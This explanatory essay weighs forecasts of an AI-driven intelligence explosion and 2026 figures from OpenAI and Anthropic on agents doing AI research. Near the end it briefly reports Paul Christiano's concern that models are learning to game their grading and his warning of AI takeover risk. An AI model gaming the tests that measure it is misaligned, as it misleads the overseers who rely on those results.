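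| λ | β | *r* | Time for each doubling of *A*, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 13% shorter |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The same |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 15% longer |

In the first row, if one doubling takes six months, the next three take about 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The infinite result is a sign that something the model leaves out must limit the growth before then.

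### What the historical record can settle

Nobody can yet measure *r* for AIs that have replaced human researchers, so forecasters estimate it from past progress. If software has improved by a steady percentage each year while the number of researchers grew, the extra labour must have just made up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. For example, if software doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, *r* is 1.5.

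This method gives the ratio of λ to β but little information about either one separately. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 fit the example, and so do 0.3 and 0.2. A low λ does not by itself lower *r*, because if extra researchers contributed little in the past and software kept improving anyway, the difficulty of finding improvements can't have been rising very quickly. So evidence that researchers get in one another's way is not by itself evidence against an intelligence explosion, though people often treat it that way.

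A low λ slows progress. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and a thousandfold rise in labour speeds progress 8-fold instead of 63-fold.

These forecasts could be wrong because λ may fall once teams grow larger than any on record. No human research field has had a billion members. If λ drops from 0.6 to 0.3 at that size, while β, the difficulty of finding improvements, stays at 0.4, *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and progress slows. So evidence that large teams work badly counts against an explosion only if they work worse than the human teams behind the original estimate of *r*.

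### Estimates that favour an explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the feedback with an imaginary laboratory that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, and the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The value of *r* is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

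For real software, Eth and Davidson relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Its central estimates of *r* were 1.4 for image recognition (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised the figure to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical data come from years when computing power was also growing fast. These adjustments are mostly judgement and are larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1. The final range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't show whether progress would accelerate.

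Progress that slows down can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. If *r* is 3, progress speeds up, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that an explosion is possible. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work. It relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though the plausible range extends well below 1 in two of them.

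Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of training efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from the recent pace, at which software improvements double that efficiency every 4.5 months. With full automation, progress would then be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The value of λ is hard to believe. As Naam points out, it means doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. A thousandfold rise would make it about 16,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take 33 minutes. Chan and colleagues don't claim this, because they start from today's pace and leave out the initial jump in labour. But they expect that jump to be enormous. OpenAI has enough compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20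 million AI researchers, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower.

Overestimating λ doesn't necessarily invalidate the forecast, because the data constrain *r* more than λ. If λ is really 0.6 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months instead of 17. The larger assumption is that AI does all the work. If people still had to do 5% of it at their old pace, progress could be at most 20 times as fast, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

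### Teams larger than any before

The standard equation implies that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Engineers have to identify, make and test improvements, usually over several rounds. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

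Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, therefore adds a second input he calls "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once.

The growth equation can represent a simple version of this. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time rises only as *A*^θ. Growth is then proportional to *A*^(θλ − β), and progress accelerates only if θ times *r* exceeds 1. If *r* is 1.5, progress is steady when θ is exactly two thirds. When θ is between two thirds and 1, progress accelerates, but more slowly than it would without the limit on useful work. When θ is 1 or more, the limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers and has no effect.

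Past data can't be used to estimate θ, because a shortage of researchers has usually limited research more than a shortage of ways to use them. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as training a small language model more efficiently. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Wang and colleagues ran a small, inconclusive test of this kind, in which teams did worse with 100 agents than with 64. Trammell expects the ease of copying AI researchers to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once.

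Ord's estimate for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents amounts to a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Understanding AI, which is close to what economists find for human teams. If the estimate held for teams far larger than any tested, a thousandfold increase in agents would speed up progress 32- to 126-fold. The similarity to human teams matters more than the figure, because it gives no reason to think that *r* is lower for agents than for humans at the sizes tested so far. Understanding AI suggests that λ may be higher for AI research, because teams do best on long tasks where they can check their progress. Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect teams to speed up AI research a hundredfold soon, but he did not rule out a threefold speedup.

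Ord also points to a limit set by the "generation time", which is how long one round of the feedback takes, from a new AI system to the successor it designs. Capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero. If every successor needs a three-month training run, there are four rounds a year, no matter how many designers there are or how clever they are.

Growth can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In one of Ord's examples, a quantity that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, so in practice it hardly matters that the quantity never becomes infinite. Forethought replies that training runs can also get shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for instance, a laboratory can finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

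Naam is the most pessimistic about the value of adding researchers. He argues that the best evidence on larger teams of agents shows logarithmic returns or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the previous one. Suppose a laboratory has 2 million AI researchers and its software becomes a thousand times as efficient. It now has 2 billion, but with logarithmic returns they accomplish only about 1.5 times as much as before. If β is 0.4, each improvement is also 16 times as hard to find, so progress is about 11 times slower than at the start.

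In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The argument about λ and β applies here too. If returns to human researchers had always been logarithmic, the extra researchers would explain little of past progress, and improvements could hardly have been getting harder to find. Naam's conclusion therefore holds only if adding agents helps less than adding people did. That may be true of copies of one model, which make the same mistakes. But studies of agent teams mostly measure how well a team does on one hard problem, and AI research has many problems that can be worked on at once.

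| Analysis | Returns to more researchers | Effect of a thousandfold rise in numbers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | In proportion, in its simple model | 1,000 times as fast | Explosion fairly likely |
| Chan and colleagues | λ = 1.40 | 16,000 times as fast | Explosion possible |
| Trammell | Diminishing, up to a ceiling | Depends on the ceiling | Explosion possible but perhaps delayed |
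| Ord | λ = 0.5 to 0.7 for agent teams | 32 to 126 times as fast | Unlimited growth by a fixed date harder than other models suggest |
| Naam | Logarithmic or worse | At most 1.5 times as fast, starting from 2 million | Explosion unlikely without breakthroughs |

### Better, faster or more numerous

In the growth equation, *L* is a single number, so a brilliant researcher counts as some fixed number of ordinary ones. In reality, that number varies enormously with the task. In the earlier example of a problem with many steps, one attempt by the better reasoner was worth as few as 180 attempts by the weaker one or as many as 200 million, depending on the number of steps.

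Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. They say *r* would then be higher than their estimate, because each gain in quality would add more to research than their model assumes. Such a limit on teams would make an explosion driven by numbers alone less likely, but it would also make every improvement in the individual researcher more valuable. Ord says that a model which counts only efficiency describes a "labour explosion", and that this is something of a lower bound, since AI researchers can also work on making their successors more intelligent.

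Speed is easier to convert into an equivalent number of researchers. If everything in a laboratory happened ten times as fast, progress would be ten times as fast. To match that only by adding researchers, the laboratory would need 46 times as many at λ = 0.6 and 316 times as many at λ = 0.4. A laboratory that can run either 10,000 copies at normal speed or 1,000 copies at ten times that speed should choose the faster copies, which would make progress 2.5 times as fast at λ = 0.6, provided that the experiments also speed up.

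In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland combine the speed, number and quality of researchers in a thought experiment about three companies. Each company has the same total compute, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
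| Researchers | None above today's median | The usual mix | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. SlowCorp has much less research labour, while AutomatedCorp is NormalCorp with 200,000 AI copies of the best human researcher, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if losing that much labour slows progress at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold.

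The number of researchers contributes little to this estimate. Greenblatt allows for an exponent λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 staff but only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold larger staff alone would make progress only 3.2 times as fast. The rest of the estimated speedup has to come from the researchers' speed and quality.

Losing research labour may slow a company more than gaining it would speed one up. A wheat farmer who loses nearly all their water loses most of the crop, but one who gets a hundred times as much water gains little. Today's companies may likewise have about the right balance of researchers and chips. SlowCorp would also suffer from using methods designed for companies with more labour, while AutomatedCorp would have decades to develop its own. A few exceptional researchers may also matter far more to a company than the quality of its median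 researcher.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the field has made progress with very different amounts of compute, which grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and are no better than our median researchers. A company of human researchers would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they could give the same reasons for expecting little from it. This is a good argument against assuming that human researchers happen to be near the point where more labour stops helping, but it isn't evidence about where that point lies. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can consistently expect little from AutomatedCorp.

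The thought experiment also assumes that the AI researchers are as varied as people. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who argued with him about it for decades. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but at present the copies are much too alike.

Quality in research often means judgement about what to try, which AI researchers call "research taste". Karpathy's agent found about one useful change in every 35 it tried. If its judgement had been good enough to find one in seven, it would have made five times as many improvements from the same number of trials. Five agents with the original judgement would together need five times as many trials to find as many.

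### Experiments and compute

Designers need so many trials because they can't predict which changes will help. The forecasts therefore represent a limited understanding of AI as a need for more compute. If a full-sized test takes a thousand times as much compute as a small one, designers who know how to extrapolate from small tests can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-sized test would take, while designers who don't know how must run the full-sized test or guess.

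Suppose that λ = 0.6 in the growth equation applies when labour and experiments grow together, and that each contributes half of that exponent. A thousandfold rise in labour alone then speeds progress only about 8-fold, because 1,000^0.3 is about 8. With β at 0.4, *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

Better software might raise *r* again. Forethought points out that when training becomes more efficient, experiments of a given size need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. If the number of experiments grows in proportion to *A*, as the number of researchers does, *r* returns to 1.5. But the largest training runs also grow. If an experiment is informative only when it is a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run, the growth in experiment size cancels the efficiency gain, and *r* stays at 0.75.

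Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether results from small models hold for large ones. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute, so designers who tested it only on small models could have underrated it. But OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and DeepMind derived its formula for Chinchilla from smaller models.

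AI researchers could also waste less compute than people do. Forethought suggests that they could find bugs before an experiment starts, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also focus on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. These changes would make each experiment more valuable, but probably not a thousand times more valuable.

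The historical estimates of *r* are inconclusive because researchers and compute grew together. If the growing supply of chips made many of the discoveries possible, the estimates are too high for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. The same problem affects current measurements. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, when the AI safety non-profit METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, some critics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster.

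### The complexity brake

In a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that intelligence gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, because each advance reveals more detail and calls for more specialised theories. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow the arrival of human-level AI.

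The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be so complicated, because the human genome holds only about 50 million bytes of information once compressed. This underestimates the difficulty, since the code that trains a language model can be even shorter, yet nobody fully understands the networks it produces. But the same example weakens Allen and Greaves's forecast, because developers built those networks without fully understanding them.

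A brake could still slow the engineering. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies the idea of a brake to AI companies, where models keep improving at each narrow task but somebody has to combine those tasks to make a better model. It predicts that more agents and compute will bring more friction and repetition, so AI will improve itself with losses that grow each round.

The growth equation already includes a brake, β. The chip industry kept up its pace against a similar brake by adding researchers, and AI researchers might do the same if their discoveries increased their numbers. Allen and Greaves's argument seriously weakens the case for an explosion only if β rises as systems become more complicated. For example, if β rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while λ stays at 0.6, *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.86.

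Forethought and Chan and colleagues both accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason for this to happen just above human ability, since people vary widely and still gain from specialising and from one another's discoveries. This argument is reasonable for the physical limit but less convincing for the complexity brake, which could start much earlier if designers can no longer work out how the parts of their systems affect one another.

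Forecasters disagree about which way the current evidence points. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, Paul Christiano predicts in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that gains will become much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also compares AI research to mathematics, since both reward persistence and have many easy discoveries left. However, AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether they were right, while a computer can usually check a formal proof with little computing power.

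## What AI laboratories have measured so far

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added large amounts of AI labour to their own research, and by the autumn both were publishing figures on it. These figures show fairly well what agents can do and how heavily researchers use them, but much less clearly whether the research itself has sped up.

### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

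These tasks were jobs that OpenAI's researchers had given to agents in the course of their work, not a test. A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company scored such jobs earlier in the year. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each job had turned out and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out jobs whose outcome was uncertain, which probably makes the agents look better than they are, because it is easier to tell whether a training run has started than whether an idea was worth trying. In the September figures, a person stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

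Results vary widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
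| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The last row is a little surprising, since a programmer can test such code for speed and errors, and agents usually do best when they can test their work. Perhaps these jobs involve changing a large, finely tuned system without breaking the rest of it.

Researchers decide what to delegate, so the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers gave agents one monitoring job for every nine jobs in the last row, agents would succeed about 30% of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would succeed 52% of the time. OpenAI warns that a change in the mix of jobs may explain part of the gain. Such a change could also hide some improvement, because researchers had started to delegate higher-level work, which is presumably harder.

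### A hundredfold more output from agents

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of AI a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October. By then agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour shifts of work per researcher every day, about 11 times as much as in May.

The number of experiments has grown much less than agents' output. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers* reports that agents' output for a typical researcher rose 124-fold between December and the September report. Over the same months, experiments per active experimenter rose to the highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Every experiment needs chips, and OpenAI's supply can't have grown a hundredfold in eight months, so the number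 of experiments can't have kept pace with agents' output unless each one became far smaller. OpenAI notes that its growing supply of compute may partly explain the record.

In August, new security restrictions cut the computing used for one kind of training on OpenAI's Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models' training onto the idle chips, which made up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, though perhaps less valuable ones, which suggests that chips were already scarce.

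OpenAI also tracks how fast its models improve, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Its own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. That would be 17% faster, but the two versions use different benchmarks, and much of the period came before researchers used agents heavily. Diminishing returns, as Naam argues, could explain why a huge rise in agents' output has brought so little visible change in pace. It could also be that most of the new output went into small jobs, or that better research takes many months to produce better models.

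To estimate the value of agents, OpenAI asked 101 research staff, in separate questions, how much of their team's headcount and how much of its compute they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents do as much as ten without, so agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The answers also imply that staff would rather lose a tenth of their team than a tenth of its compute.

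### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has concentrated on measuring how much of the work AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, proposes that laboratories publish this figure regularly. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

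By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic worked out these shares from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The shares also don't measure how much Claude speeds up the work. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because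 Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes*. In the second quarter, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", The Decoder reports. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

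Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that eight times as much code means coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI has made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026).

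These estimates can both be right because a researcher's output and the pace of research are different quantities. If λ is 0.6, for example, doubling everyone's output makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and quadrupling it about 2.3 times as fast.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

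### Six days on an unpublished question

Benchmarks of AI research are also an uncertain guide, because agents might solve textbook problems well and still be unable to improve the highly tuned methods that leading laboratories use (METR, 2026).

A group led from Princeton University ran a test closer to real research, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The group asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down the questions their papers addressed. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and compute to answer the same questions and write their own papers. The agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and firmly rejected both.

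The group spent more than a hundred hours reading records of the agents' work. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviews of their drafts raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although they had been told to use it.

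Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The lead researchers are well-known sceptics about explosive AI progress, a bias they discuss openly. Some members of the group thought the agents failed because they lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had become stuck on an early idea. A reader commented that the software around the model, which managed its time and called for reviews, may have contributed to the failure.

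More agents might not have helped much, since poor judgement held the agents back before they ran out of money. If a model tends to abandon a good idea after one bad test, its copies will probably do the same. A group with a shared record might do better if one copy kept working on the idea, but only if the others could tell that it was right to persist.

### More code than finished software

Two studies of programmers show how a large increase in activity can lead to a smaller increase in what reaches people outside the company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes proposed per developer did double, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before.

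Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With a 180% increase, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise proportionately either.

The studies disagree about how much the extra work is worth. In He and colleagues' data, it appears to be as sound as the old work, so one might expect nearly twice as much finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that most of the extra activity led to no new release. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. A change can be good enough to keep without adding anything users want, and developers told to double their output can split one change into two.

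Work is likely to pile up at the review stage, as the title of He and colleagues' paper suggests. AI can do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, Claude now checks every proposed change to the code. The company tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service and found that it would have caught about a third of them, which leaves many for people to find.

### Whether AI research will go the way of mathematics

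Paul Christiano predicts that AI will soon automate AI research as it has automated mathematics. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If so, some of the successes that laboratories count may not be real. OpenAI's researchers already find that work that looks finished can need a lot of correction.

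The recent trend fits his forecast fairly well. Between March and October, the odds that an agent would complete a two-to-four-hour task at OpenAI nearly tripled, from about 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds rise by the same factor in the next seven months, agents will complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027, and about 66% of those that take four to eight hours. These projections are based on only two data points and don't cover work that takes a person months.

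There are also early signs that agents contribute ideas. OpenAI's researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every main idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas.

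On the more cautious reading, judgement, review and compute will limit the gains however good agents become at other work. AI as Normal Technology bases this view on Amdahl's law. If agents do 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, the whole job gets done only about nine times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

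For 2026, the cautious reading fits the measurements better, because agents' output grew far faster than anything resembling finished research. Christiano's comparison with mathematics works best for research whose success can be tested quickly, such as making an existing model cheaper to run. Companies already use agents productively for that. No quick test shows which idea deserves a month of a laboratory's chips. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than agents at making that choice, but one of them had no confidence that this would last.
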